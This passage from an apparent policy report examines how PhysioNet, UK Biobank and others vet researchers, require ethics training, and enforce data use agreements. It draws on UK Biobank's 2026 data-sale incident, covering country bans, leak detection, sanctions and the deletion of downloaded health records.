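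Of these measures, the review of data management is the most relevant to borrowed accounts. The people who borrowed them had never applied to UK Biobank, so closer identity checks on applicants would not have found them. Asking the hospitals how they controlled their researchers' accounts might have revealed the problem, if the hospitals had answered honestly.

### Exclusion by country in the United States

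Some researchers cannot get access even if they prove their identity. The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, which implements an executive order of February 2024, limits the transfer of large sets of sensitive data about Americans to six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The US government worries that these countries' governments could use the data for espionage or blackmail, or to develop AI and weapons. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and full enforcement began three months later.

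The rule defines "covered persons" more by residence and employer than by nationality. The version the Justice Department published in January 2025 includes organisations based in one of the six countries or at least half owned by one of them, foreigners who work for those organisations, and foreigners who live mainly in those countries. The department can also add people by name. A Portuguese citizen who moves to a university in Shanghai is covered, while a Chinese citizen at a Portuguese university normally is not. A Chinese citizen studying in Boston is not normally covered either, because they count as a US person while in the United States.

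The rule also depends on the size of the dataset. It applies to human genomic data on more than 100 Americans, other molecular data (such as protein measurements) on more than 1,000, and health data on more than 10,000. MIMIC-IV is about 36 times the threshold for health data, but a small specialist dataset from a single ward might fall below it.

The rule applies even if the data are de-identified, pseudonymised or encrypted. It may therefore forbid PhysioNet from licensing MIMIC-IV to a laboratory in Beijing, even though HIPAA no longer restricts the dataset. HIPAA aims to protect individual patients from exposure, whereas the Justice Department is also concerned with what a foreign government could learn from data on a whole population, or by combining the records with other data it holds.

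Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked access to certain datasets for covered persons and for anyone with an affiliation or internet address in one of these countries. An internet address only roughly indicates who is covered. An American professor visiting Shanghai is not a covered person unless the department has named them, but would be unable to download the data. A user in Shanghai who connects through a VPN in Singapore would appear to be in Singapore, so PhysioNet would have to rely on the affiliation they declared.

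The rule may not have required all of this. It chiefly prohibits data brokerage, meaning the sale or licensing of data and similar commercial deals, and MIMIC is free. It also exempts activities under federal grants, and the NIH has funded PhysioNet. The Justice Department said it did not mean to restrict research collaborations that involve no payment or other exchange. However, PhysioNet's users sign a licence and make promises to get the data, which could count as giving something in return. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a university research group has good reason not to rely on the argument that the rule doesn't apply.

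Since 4 April 2025, the NIH has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories, regardless of how many people a dataset covers.

### Applicants from abroad in Britain

UK Biobank bars researchers in Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, or whose institutions are there. Five of the seven are also on the American list. The important difference is China, which UK Biobank does not bar and which has by far the largest research workforce of any country on either list. (UK Biobank's answers to common questions still tell applicants that the data are available to bona fide researchers regardless of location, which is not quite right.)

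UK Biobank actively sought Chinese researchers. In 2019 it held a meeting in Beijing to encourage them, and two of its main funders sent senior people. Its volunteers had consented to health research by scientists anywhere in the world, but some evidently had not expected this to include researchers in China. UK Biobank reports that 166 people withdrew from the study after earlier press coverage of its use by researchers there. By comparison, by 22 May 2026, a month after the attempted sale became public, 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal because of it.

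The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, gives new guidance to organisations that hold human genomic data and receive government funding. It covers how they should decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when somebody applies from outside the UK. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which coordinates the governance of British health research, welcomed the guidance's emphasis on secure environments, controls on international access and the Five Safes.

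The British guidance is looser than the US rule, which defines covered persons and sets numerical thresholds. British custodians have more discretion and are responsible if they use it badly. The guidance also covers fewer kinds of data. It applies to UK Biobank, which has sequenced all its volunteers' genomes, but would not apply to a British collection of hospital records with no genetic data.

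Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs a national library of patients' genomes, already had a similar policy. According to its *Privacy notice*, researchers abroad can use the library only if their country meets certain conditions, and they must do their analysis in the company's secure environment. A country test matters less there than at PhysioNet, because an approved user cannot simply copy the records out and pass them to somebody else.

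### Whether country bans are worth it

The best argument for excluding countries is that data use agreements are harder to enforce in some places than in others. A custodian can sue a university in Toronto or complain to its regulator. UK Biobank's investigation of the April 2026 listings depended heavily on accounts from the Chinese hospitals involved, which it had little means of verifying. UK Biobank also needed help from two governments and Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the marketplace, to have the listings taken down. A ban like the American one would have kept those hospitals off the platform. Chinese researchers who signed in good faith may also have no real choice about handing over the data if their government demands it.

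Banning users from certain countries does not remove copies that people already have, and PhysioNet offered MIMIC for download for years before July 2025. A ban also would not stop a capable intelligence service, which could recruit an approved researcher in a permitted country or steal a university's files. It does make bulk collection less convenient, and it may deter casual sellers of the data.

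But blocking by country also excludes many people who have done nothing wrong. An intensive care doctor in Tehran who wants to check whether an American prediction model suits local patients can no longer use those PhysioNet datasets, and has no equivalent. Roger Mark, PhysioNet's co-founder, who died in July 2026, wanted data to be "available for use by essentially the entire world community of research people". PhysioNet told the affected users that the blocks were not a judgement on their work and offered to explore legal ways of giving them access. Its open datasets remain available, but they do not include the full MIMIC-IV.

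A custodian that excludes a country also loses the honest researchers there who might have warned it about others' misconduct. An anonymous email from a researcher alerted UK Biobank to the attempted sale, and another researcher sent a tip about a training company. UK Biobank presumes that both researchers were in China.

On balance, the case for a ban is stronger for data that people can download than for data that stay in a secure environment. Once data are downloaded, their protection depends on the user's conduct and on whether a court can reach the user. If staff inspect every file before it leaves the secure environment, the custodian can accept more risk in deciding who gets access, although an approved user could still read individual records on the screen.

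### Delays, and applicants without an institution

PhysioNet relies on human reviewers and has run short of them at least three times. In March 2020, it warned applicants of significant delays because so many people were applying (PhysioNet, 2020). It gave the same reason in 2022 for waits of up to 45 days (PhysioNet, 2022). In June 2026, it warned of delays again after staffing changes in the research group, which suggests that the process depends on very few people. It did not estimate how long those delays would last.

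Applications are often delayed because the applicant's reference has not replied. SabariNathan (2023), in *Regarding credential approval*, a post on the forum of a competition to classify chest X-rays, quoted a message in which PhysioNet told applicants that it aimed to decide within four weeks and that a longer wait probably meant the reference had not replied. The competition's organisers could not help because they had no part in credentialing. PhysioNet does not expedite anyone's application, which is fair, but a student on a twelve-week course can lose half of it if a professor does not answer the reference request.

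Even so, PhysioNet is quick compared with UK Biobank. UK Biobank aimed to review registrations within 10 working days, but took an average of 15 weeks from application to data release, more than twice the 45 days PhysioNet warned of in 2022. The two figures are not quite comparable, because UK Biobank's 15 weeks also covered project review, payment and a contract with every institution involved. During its closure in 2026, UK Biobank stopped taking applications for new projects and aimed to resume late in the year.

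These checks are hardest on people who work outside a recognised institution. UK Biobank excludes them because it requires researchers to work for an organisation with a track record in health research. The same requirement could exclude a new university in a poor country, which may struggle to build a track record without access to data. APTOS, by contrast, lets independent researchers write "None" under affiliation. PhysioNet does not formally require an institutional address, but an applicant with a webmail account and no supervisor lacks most of what its staff look for. A retired statistician who could use MIMIC well would probably have to find a former colleague to act as a reference.

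UK Biobank also charges a fee, reduced to £500 plus tax for students if a supervisor registers and joins the application. PhysioNet is free, so a student whose department has no money can still apply.

Long waits may also weaken the check. A new doctoral student whose application has been pending for six weeks usually works near somebody who already has the data. The supervisor wants results, the files are on the laboratory's server, and PhysioNet will probably approve the application eventually. Many people in that position would start using the data before they were approved, without telling anyone.

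## Ethics and privacy training

Besides checking applicants' identities, PhysioNet requires anyone seeking access to MIMIC to take a course in the ethics of research on people, which should teach them how to treat the records. Applicants can finish the course by themselves in an afternoon, without waiting for a professor to answer an email. Of the six threats, the course mainly addresses the careless user and the colleague who lends out a password.

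### The course PhysioNet asks for

PhysioNet recommends the CITI course "Data or Specimens Only Research". According to *How to Register and Complete Training*, a guide from MIT's research ethics committee (COUHES), it is one of three basic courses and is for researchers whose data or samples someone else has already collected. The other two are for people who run biomedical studies and for people who run social or behavioural ones.

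PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV v2.2* lists 13 topics for the course. Four are closely relevant to people who download MIMIC: privacy and confidentiality, assessing risk, research based on records, and HIPAA. Others cover history, regulations, conflicts of interest and the definition of human subjects research. The list also includes genetics, research with children, international research and social science methods, although MIMIC-IV has no genetic data and covers only adults.

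MIT's *Problem Set 0* (2025), an assignment for a class on machine learning in healthcare, told students to allow several hours for the videos and quizzes. PhysioNet's instructions do not give a pass mark. Learners at Montana State University need an average of 80% across the quizzes in a similar CITI course, which takes about two and a half hours (Montana State University's *Human Subjects Research Training*).

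The Montana version has eight compulsory modules and an optional one on HIPAA. Two people can therefore complete courses with nearly the same name even though only one of them has studied the American privacy rule. This is a good reason for PhysioNet to insist on the full report, which lists each module with its date and score. A certificate shows only that the applicant finished a course.

MIT treats the training as valid for three years, after which researchers take a shorter refresher. Montana State treats it as valid for five years. An expiry date restricts access less at PhysioNet than on a closed platform, because a user whose training has lapsed may still have the files on a laptop.

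The free MIT affiliation is worth having. CITI charges independent learners $249 for its longer biomedical course, as CITI Program's *Biomedical (Biomed) Comprehensive* shows.

### Why people who only analyse data take it

The training grew out of abuses in medical research. After the Second World War, an American court at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and set out rules for experiments on people, the first of which required voluntary consent. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. It deceived them about their illness and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure.

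The outcry over Tuskegee led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The Act created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for American research ethics. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence requires them to weigh possible harm against possible benefit, and justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

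Training became a general condition of funding only in 2000, when the NIH began requiring it for key staff on the human research it paid for. Federal regulators had recently suspended research at several universities, and 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger had died in a gene therapy trial. A group of institutions founded CITI the same year, largely to meet the new demand. Its history module still covers these events and the Belmont principles.

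People who only analyse de-identified records are at the edge of this system. Federal rules on human subjects generally apply when a researcher deals with living people or obtains private information that identifies them, and a MIMIC user does neither. Universities draw the line in different places:

- Harvard's school of public health requires training for work with data that somebody can link back to individuals, and for all lead investigators regardless (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Regulatory affairs and research compliance*).
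- MIT also requires it of people who analyse de-identified or even anonymous data for a clinical investigation, under MIT COUHES's *Human Subject Training Policy*.
- Georgia Tech counts the analysis of data as involvement with human subjects, according to Sunlab, a research group there that taught a class using MIMIC.

For many users, then, PhysioNet requires the course even though the law does not. MIT justifies the extra care by saying that the records describe patients' treatment in detail even without their names. The waiver of consent is probably a stronger reason, because patients who never agreed to take part depend heavily on how strangers handle their records. It seems reasonable to ask users to spend an afternoon on the course.

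### Training at UK Biobank and All of Us

UK Biobank began giving data to researchers in 2012. It developed its current compulsory training only in 2024, when it moved most researchers from downloaded files to its own online platform. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the training reminded researchers of their obligations, helped them learn the platform quickly, and protected the platform from a rush of new users.

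Huma B's *Researcher training now available* lists three courses for UK Biobank's users and gives existing users until 31 March 2025 to finish them. UK Biobank made two of the courses, an introduction to its resources (13 minutes) and an introduction to the platform (27 minutes), each with a short test and a pass mark of 80%. The third is a general course on confidentiality and data protection from the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder. It should take no more than an hour, according to *'Safe People' requirements and resources* from HIC, a data service in Dundee that accepts the same course. The three courses should therefore take no more than 100 minutes in total, plus the tests.

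UK Biobank later added a fourth module, which covers code repositories (websites where researchers store and share their programs). UK Biobank's current requirements are stricter about dates than MIT's. Applicants must have taken the MRC course within the past 12 months, and existing users will take a yearly refresher from 2027 (UK Biobank's *Researcher training courses*). UK Biobank suspends people who do not complete the training. Its staff also review the MRC certificate, which must show a name, date and score (UK Biobank's *I've completed training, when will my profile be updated?*).

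The tests are not demanding. The MRC quiz has ten questions and a pass mark of 70%. In *MRC Research, GDPR & Confidentiality Training*, the Alan Turing Institute tells its researchers that they can skip the videos and go straight to the quiz if they have taken the course before. Frequent renewal may therefore show little beyond a researcher's ability to pass the quiz.

All of Us writes its own course on responsible research and requires its users to renew it every year. The course focuses particularly on studies that could stigmatise a group of people, a harm that can occur even if nobody identifies a patient. Researchers take further training before they use the programme's more sensitive tier, which includes genetic data.

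The general course PhysioNet chose has two advantages over both. A researcher who has already taken it for another purpose may be able to submit the same report, and PhysioNet does not have to write or mark anything. But a general course cannot go into much detail about the mistakes people make with a particular dataset.

### What the course leaves out

CITI's module on records-based research covers the risks of such research and introduces confidentiality and federal privacy law. The HIPAA module covers the security measures needed to protect privacy. A user who takes both seriously should learn that records without names still need protection.

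None of the 13 topics is specifically about re-identification, computer security or AI. CITI Program's *New Modules* announces two modules on AI in human-subjects research, one on ethics and one on regulation, but they belong to a separate course on technology. UCLA Health's *CITI Training Required Courses* requires CITI modules on big data and harm to groups, neither of which is on PhysioNet's list.

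This is a serious gap, because most of what can go wrong with MIMIC is practical. A researcher might print ten rows of a table to check a program, then publish the notebook with the output still in it. Another might paste a discharge summary into a chatbot. PhysioNet has rules on chatbots, but they are separate from the course. PhysioNet also forbids authors from publishing a patient's note or X-ray from MIMIC as an example in a paper without that patient's explicit consent, which a user can hardly obtain when the patient is anonymous. A general course has no particular reason to mention this rule, and a well-meaning author could easily break it.

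UK Biobank's module on code repositories is much closer to the problem, but *Researcher training* describes its subject as managing shared code for reproducible analysis, which is a different aim from keeping patient data out of the code. UK Biobank has also produced two optional modules, one on its new output checks and one on returning to the platform, which includes researchers' responsibilities.

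### Whether ethics training works

Research offers limited evidence that ethics courses for scientists work. *A meta-analysis of ethics instruction effectiveness in the sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. In the better programmes, participants discussed real cases and practised making decisions, which is typical of a seminar but not of an online quiz taken alone.

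*A meta-analytic comparison of face-to-face and online delivery in ethics instruction* (Todd, Torrence and colleagues, 2017) covered 66 studies of 106 courses with 10,069 participants. Courses that mixed online and classroom teaching did best. Online teaching was most effective when it kept to rules and compliance, while face-to-face teaching was better for learning how to reason through a problem. This is moderately good news for PhysioNet, since it mostly needs users to learn rules.

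A weakness of this research is that evaluators usually measure what people know, or how they judge an invented case, soon after the course. These measures don't show whether people will apply what they learned later, under deadline pressure. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have to do with scientists' misbehavior?*, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007) surveyed thousands of NIH-funded scientists about their training and their own misbehaviour. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether training prevents misbehaviour. The survey cannot settle the matter, because scientists chose what to admit, and institutions with more problems may also do more training.

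These studies covered research ethics in general, and none tested whether people who take CITI's course leak fewer patient records. A data repository could test whether training helps fairly easily, by giving a random half of its new users an extra module on publishing code and then searching public code repositories for dataset files posted by each group.

Even effective training would leave considerable risk in a large user base. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it suspended its platform in April 2026. If, for illustration, one in 200 of them published a data file by mistake, that would be about 143 people. A course that halved the rate would still leave about 71, and a single careless upload can expose the data of hundreds of thousands of patients.

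### A box to tick

Some applicants regard the course as a formality, and it is easy to see why. Georgia Tech's *BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon* (2026), a guide for teams in an AI competition, lists the course among the steps for getting access, along with which questions to answer on the enrolment form and which PDF to download. The guide includes a reminder not to share data or passwords, but a student could reasonably conclude that the aim is to get the PDF, especially since teams using one of the competition's open datasets need no training.

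The quizzes are also weak evidence of learning, because applicants take them on their own computers, where any current language model could answer the questions for them. The training takes time as well. If all 28,582 of UK Biobank's researchers spent 100 minutes on its original three courses, the total would be about 47,600 hours, or roughly 28 years of full-time work for one person.

A more serious objection is that a custodian may rely on training where it needs a technical barrier. Before April 2026, UK Biobank's platform had no automatic check for patient-level data that a researcher had altered and labelled as results. UK Biobank prohibited disguising data in this way and reinforced the rule with training, but the sellers who had borrowed colleagues' accounts never had to take it.

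Defenders of the requirement can accept most of this and still want to keep it, partly because training makes it harder to plead ignorance. A researcher who has passed a module on confidentiality can't plausibly claim to have thought that de-identified records were free to pass around, and PhysioNet has a dated report showing that they passed. This helps with discipline after a breach even if the researcher learned nothing, though researchers can still plead ignorance of anything the course left out.

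The course also deters casual applicants, since someone who is merely curious about hospital records will probably not sit through several hours of research ethics to see them. It does not deter a person who plans to sell the data and will readily give up an afternoon, but it may deter an honest student with a deadline.

The best argument for the course is probably that it sets a common minimum. Many MIMIC users come from computer science, and some will never have dealt with an ethics committee or thought of a row in a table as somebody's stay in intensive care. Their own universities may not require any training for de-identified data. Even a mediocre course is better than nothing for these people, and requiring it takes PhysioNet little effort.

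The training would be a better minimum if it covered the mistakes users are likely to make. PhysioNet can already set different courses for different datasets. It could ask MIMIC users to spend half an hour learning how to clear data from notebooks, check a folder before publishing it and choose where to run a language model. It could drop the genetics module to make room.

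## The data use agreement and how it is enforced

After PhysioNet approves an applicant's identity and training, the applicant signs a data use agreement, which is the main source of a user's legal duty to protect MIMIC's records. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* has ten one-sentence clauses, and each researcher signs it alone.

### The ten clauses

| Clause | What the user agrees to | Harm it addresses | How a breach might come to light |
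|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to try to identify any person or institution | Exposure of a patient | The user tells someone or publishes the result |
| 2 | To take care not to reveal identities in papers or other communications | Accidental exposure | A reader notices |
| 3 | Not to share access with anyone | Use by people PhysioNet has not checked | A copy turns up online, or a colleague reports it |
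| 4 | To take reasonable care over security | Theft or loss of the files | The user owns up, or the thief publishes them |
| 5 | To report identifying details found in the data | Names that de-identification missed | Hardly ever |
| 6 | To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Commercial or hostile use | A patent, product or paper reveals the purpose |
| 7 | To complete training and submit proof | Careless handling | PhysioNet checks the training report |
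| 8 | To state a general purpose in the application | Undeclared uses | Somebody compares the application with later papers |
| 9 | To publish the code if they openly share results | Research that nobody can check | A paper appears without code |
| 10 | To keep these obligations after the agreement ends | Misuse by former users | In the same ways as for current users |

Breaches of clause 9 are the easiest to spot, since any reader can look for a link to the code. But that clause protects the quality of research, and breaches of the clauses that protect patients mostly leave no trace unless the user talks, publishes or loses control of a copy of the data.

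Clause 1 covers attempts, so PhysioNet would not have to prove that a user had found the right patient. The clause has no exception for people who want to test the de-identification. A team that matched MIMIC's notes to news reports of car crashes to measure the re-identification risk would apparently breach it unless PhysioNet had given permission.

PhysioNet's users may combine MIMIC with other data as long as they are not trying to identify anyone. China Kadoorie Biobank, a large study of volunteers, forbids users to link its data with other data unless their approved application clearly describes the link. The biobank's rule is easier to enforce because a reviewer can see in a researcher's code that two files have been joined, but not why.

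Clause 3 does not make an exception for colleagues who have their own approval, and PhysioNet also applies it to outside AI services.

Clause 4 of PhysioNet's agreement requires "reasonable and prudent care" but lists no specific measures, such as an encrypted disk or a locked office. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) requires the institution to have a written security policy, put a skilled person in charge of it and train everyone who handles the data. PhysioNet's vaguer standard will not go out of date, but a user may learn what it required only after something has gone wrong.

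Clause 5 requires a user who finds a surname in a discharge summary to promptly email its location to PhysioNet, which can then correct the next release but not the copies people already have. Almost nobody could find out if a user failed to report one. The agreement doesn't require users to report a stolen laptop or a data file they have published by mistake. UK Biobank, by contrast, requires institutions to report suspected incidents, including near misses, within 24 hours.

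The agreement has no end date, and under clause 10 a researcher who leaves the field next year still may not share the files in 2040. However, the agreement does not require anyone to delete anything.

A companion document, PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0*, contains most of the same promises and names the other party, MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology. The licence also requires users to keep their training up to date, whereas the data use agreement requires only that they have completed it. The licence disclaims liability on the laboratory's side for faulty data. Neither document specifies which country's law applies.

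### Whether a company can build a product

Clause 6 limits users to "lawful use in scientific research". Neither document defines the phrase or mentions companies, profit or products.

Suppose a company makes a bedside alarm for septic shock. Its staff would be doing research if they used MIMIC to study whether a certain blood pressure pattern precedes shock and published their findings, even though a company pays them. Replaying MIMIC records in a sales demonstration would clearly not be research. Training the alarm's algorithm on MIMIC and then selling the alarm is harder to classify. The company could argue that developing and testing an algorithm is scientific work, and that it is no longer using the records by the time it sells the alarm. But users agree to research as their "sole purpose", and a company that trains an algorithm in order to sell it has another purpose.

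The second reading seems closer to the wording, though a court could reasonably go either way. A company that wants to rely on the first should ask PhysioNet in writing before it trains anything. (Whether it may distribute the trained model is a separate question.)

The duty to publish code does little to discourage secretive commercial use. Clause 9 imposes this duty only on users who openly share their results, so a company that keeps its findings to itself does not have to release its code.

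British data protection law is clearer. According to the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), legislation passed in 2025 treats research as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way, whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. This suggests that research can be both scientific and commercial, though it does not settle the meaning of an American contract.

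UK Biobank accepts companies as users, and under its 2022 agreement they own their inventions and may patent drugs, diagnostic tests and other technology. They may not patent the links between genes and traits in the data, or stop other approved researchers from using data the companies generate. They must make reasonable efforts to publish their findings within six months of finishing the project, although they can hold back details while they apply for a patent. The NIH lets institutions that deposit genetic data restrict some datasets to not-for-profit use.

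UK Biobank can also check a company's purpose better than PhysioNet can, because it has an approved project on record, while PhysioNet has only the general purpose that the user gave when applying. When reviewing annual and final reports, UK Biobank compares publications and patents with the project's approved scope and asks the institution to explain any mismatch.

People may object to commercial use of their data even when the rules allow it. UK Biobank reports that 31 volunteers withdrew after press coverage of insurance companies using its data. MIMIC's patients have no comparable way to object, since the hospital never asked for their consent.

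### Individual and institutional agreements

| | PhysioNet | UK Biobank (2022 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs as a party | The researcher | The institution |
| Regular reports | None | Yearly, on progress and compliance |
| Notice of a suspected leak | No specific duty | Within 24 hours |
| Audit | No stated right | After a suspected serious incident, at most once a year |
| Limit on what the user's side may owe | None stated | The access charges, but no limit for the most serious breaches |
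| End of the project | No end date | Destroy the data and confirm it in writing |
| Courts | Not stated | England |

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012) made the lead researcher a party alongside the institution. Under the 2022 version, the lead researcher signs only to confirm having read and understood the terms, and the institution is fully liable for what its researchers do. The institution can also discipline its staff, which UK Biobank cannot do, but researchers may take less care over a contract they are not party to.

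The limit on liability is low, since the access charges for a project's first three years are only a few thousand pounds. It does not apply if the institution shares the data with an unauthorised person, tries to identify a volunteer, breaks the rules on data protection or causes a security incident. UK Biobank could then claim its full losses, but it would have to prove them. It could probably add up its legal and investigation costs, but would find it hard to put a figure on any loss of trust among its half a million volunteers.

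Volunteers cannot enforce the agreement, because it gives no rights to third parties. For countries whose data protection law the UK has not recognised as adequate, such as China, UK Biobank adds standard clauses that let volunteers enforce some protections, though they are unlikely to sue an institution abroad.

PhysioNet's data use agreement contains no limit on users' liability, but few users could pay substantial damages, and their employers are not parties to it. If a postdoc leaks MIMIC from a university server, MIT can complain to the university but cannot sue it under the agreement.

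The NIH's terms are closer to UK Biobank's. The lead researcher and the institution must report on the project each year and tell the NIH about any data incident within 24 hours. All of Us combines the two kinds of agreement. The institution has a contract, and each researcher also accepts a code of conduct.

Institutional agreements need people to administer them. UK Biobank suspends access if an annual report is late, and may end the agreement if the report is still missing after three months. NHS England, which supplies UK Biobank with hospital records, audited it remotely in March 2025 and looked at 25 recipients of the data. Six had not completed their latest annual report, but the auditors accepted UK Biobank's explanations and judged all six compliant. They rated the overall risk as low, but a year later sellers in China advertised data from the platform.

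The auditors mainly checked signatures, reports and approvals, most of which were in order. They did not test whether a researcher would share a password with a colleague.

### How a custodian finds out

Users rarely report their own breaches, so custodians need other ways to detect them. UK Biobank pseudonymises its data by giving each project a different set of codes for the same volunteers, which also gives it one of its best tools for tracing leaks. If a file leaks, its analysts can use the codes to identify the project that received it. They traced one of the 2026 listings this way from a screenshot. The method cannot identify the person who took the file, and it fails if someone replaces the codes.

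PhysioNet can't tell from a leaked copy of MIMIC which user it came from, because everyone who downloads a given release gets the same files with the same patient numbers. If a copy appeared on a website, PhysioNet would recognise it immediately, but any of thousands of users could have leaked it. Giving each user different patient numbers would make copies traceable, but it would also make it harder for researchers to check each other's work.

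UK Biobank also looks for leaked copies. Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, automated tools search the main code-sharing sites every day. They first scan the history of every file for patterns such as participant codes. AI agents then read the suspicious repositories to judge whether they contain real data, and staff check the findings. Researchers must also give UK Biobank the names of their public code accounts. These searches are good at catching careless users who post files openly, but they cannot detect a copy passed privately on a memory stick.

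Under the 2022 version of the agreement, UK Biobank may audit an institution only when it reasonably believes that a security incident or other serious incident has occurred. The Oversight Committee's report recommends auditing whether institutions have deleted old data, and notes that the agreement allows this. The 2022 condition might be met if an institution has ignored several requests to confirm deletion, but probably not if it has confirmed deletion, even falsely.

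### Sanctions and their limits

The quickest sanction is loss of access, which matters a great deal to researchers in the middle of a project. When UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone in April 2026, users wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones. But it is a much weaker sanction against someone who has already downloaded the data. PhysioNet can end its agreement with a MIMIC user at any time, but the user will still have the files.

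UK Biobank can also ban a whole institution indefinitely and inform its funders and regulators. This gives colleagues and managers a reason to care how one researcher behaves, but it can also punish people who did nothing wrong. After the attempted sale, UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital because participant codes from their joint project appeared in a listing. The dataset the Beijing hospital obtained from the seller turned out to come from another hospital's project, and nobody has explained how the joint project's codes got into the listing. UK Biobank kept the ban but may reconsider it when the investigation ends.

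It can also be hard to decide how far a ban should extend. UK Biobank also banned the Second Xiangya Hospital, which belongs to Central South University, and the university has its own approved projects. If the ban covers only the hospital, a researcher there might still get the data through a university colleague, but extending it to the whole university would stop many unrelated studies.

Lawsuits are slow by comparison. Under UK Biobank's agreement, the two sides must negotiate, then refer the dispute to senior staff, then try mediation before suing, which can take up to about 50 working days. UK Biobank can ask an English court for an urgent order in the meantime, but an English order does not by itself bind a website or seller abroad. To collect damages from a foreign hospital, UK Biobank would normally have to persuade a court in that country to recognise the English judgment.

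MIT would find it even harder to enforce the agreement against PhysioNet's users, who are individuals in more than 180 countries. It might have to argue about which court should hear the case and which law applied before it could argue about the breach.

Regulators can pursue people who never signed a data use agreement. In April 2026, the criminal investigations team at the Information Commissioner's Office contacted UK Biobank about a possible offence by a third party under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the data holder's consent. The Act also makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without consent. But the only penalty for either offence is a fine, and a British regulator has little power over a suspect in China.

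The NIH can put extra pressure on researchers who use its data because it funds many of their institutions. In one early breach of its rules, researchers published a paper on the genetics of addiction in *PNAS* before an embargo on the NIH data had ended, and they retracted it in 2009. The breach was unusually easy to prove because the paper and its publication date were the evidence.

### Deletion

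Deletion is a good test of these agreements because the institution's promise is undisputed, yet the custodian still struggles to check whether the data were deleted. When a UK Biobank project ends, the institution may keep its results but must destroy the data or make them permanently inaccessible, and confirm this in writing.

UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before it moved researchers to its platform. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted the data, despite reminders. If all 700 were among those 1,500, nearly half of them had not confirmed deletion.

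Some of these institutions have probably deleted the data but forgot to reply or lost the only person who knew about the project. But some of the institutions that did confirm deletion may still have copies, because a lead researcher can honestly report deleting the main folder without knowing about a nightly backup or a former student's laptop. NHS England's auditors had pointed out this weakness in 2025, when they found that UK Biobank did not ask recipients to say where they had stored the data or how they had destroyed them, or to provide evidence of the destruction.

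In April 2026, about 1,200 projects could still keep downloaded data, but all of them are due to delete it by April 2027. About 200 institutions also had exemptions from the ban on new downloads, typically until the end of 2026.

The Oversight Committee recommended collecting confirmations quickly and auditing the riskier cases. Visiting all 700 institutions for two days each would take one auditor more than six years. Even a careful auditor can inspect only the machines that the institution reveals. After the attempted sale, Tongji Hospital told UK Biobank that it had inspected every storage device used by the person responsible and found no other UK Biobank data. This is much better evidence than a one-line email, but UK Biobank still had to rely on the hospital's own account.

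UK Biobank's best leverage is probably future access. An institution that has finished with UK Biobank has little to lose by ignoring its emails, but a large university usually has other researchers who want the data. Every user is currently locked out of the platform, and UK Biobank has made deletion of old data a condition of returning. According to Caixin, Rory Collins announced on 22 October that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, and that researchers would return in stages once the government and the health data authorities agreed. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening. UK Biobank will lose most of this leverage if it readmits institutions before they confirm deletion.

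PhysioNet has no comparable backlog because it doesn't require researchers to delete the data. Researchers have less paperwork as a result and can recheck old results years later. However, people can only guess how many copies of MIMIC exist, and a former user who keeps the files on a secure old laptop doesn't violate the agreement.

### Whether a promise is worth anything

Critics of these agreements argue that a signature does not physically prevent anyone from misusing data. The people who copied UK Biobank's data through borrowed accounts broke a contract that their hospitals, rather than they themselves, had signed. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that checking people before access and then trusting them has practical and ethical limits. Inoue wants to keep the existing reviews but continue oversight for as long as anyone has the data,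 with institutions accountable for what happens to it.

This criticism is largely right about people who intend to sell the data, because signing an agreement does little to stop them. It is weaker for the much larger group who mean no harm. A doctoral student who has promised not to share MIMIC has a simple reason to refuse when a friend asks for a copy, and many people keep promises even when nobody checks.

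The agreement also gives the custodian grounds to act. The Chinese hospitals had accepted terms that allowed UK Biobank to demand explanations, require them to delete their data and ban them. Without a contract, UK Biobank would have had to rely mainly on data protection law, which is difficult to enforce abroad. MIT would be in a worse position without one, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified records.

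How much the agreement deters a would-be wrongdoer depends on both detection and punishment:

expected cost of a breach = chance that the custodian finds out × cost of the sanction

Suppose a ban would cost a researcher £200,000 in future earnings and the chance of detection is 1%. The expected cost is £2,000, which someone tempted to sell the data might accept. Raising the chance of detection to 10% would increase the expected cost to £20,000. A custodian that already imposes permanent bans cannot easily make the punishment ten times worse, so it would do better to raise the chance of detection through searches, traceable copies and audits.

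Other institutions also have to hear about sanctions to be deterred by them. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank defended itself in a recent dispute by pointing out that it had previously sanctioned Yale University. The group looked through the public list of projects and found none that UK Biobank had obviously closed for breaking the rules, while many of Yale's were continuing. It concluded that any sanction must have been minor, but a temporary suspension might not appear on the list. With little effort, UK Biobank could publish a short entry for each confirmed breach, giving the institution, the rule it broke and the penalty.

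## Breaches by people with approved access: the UK Biobank exposures of 2025 and 2026

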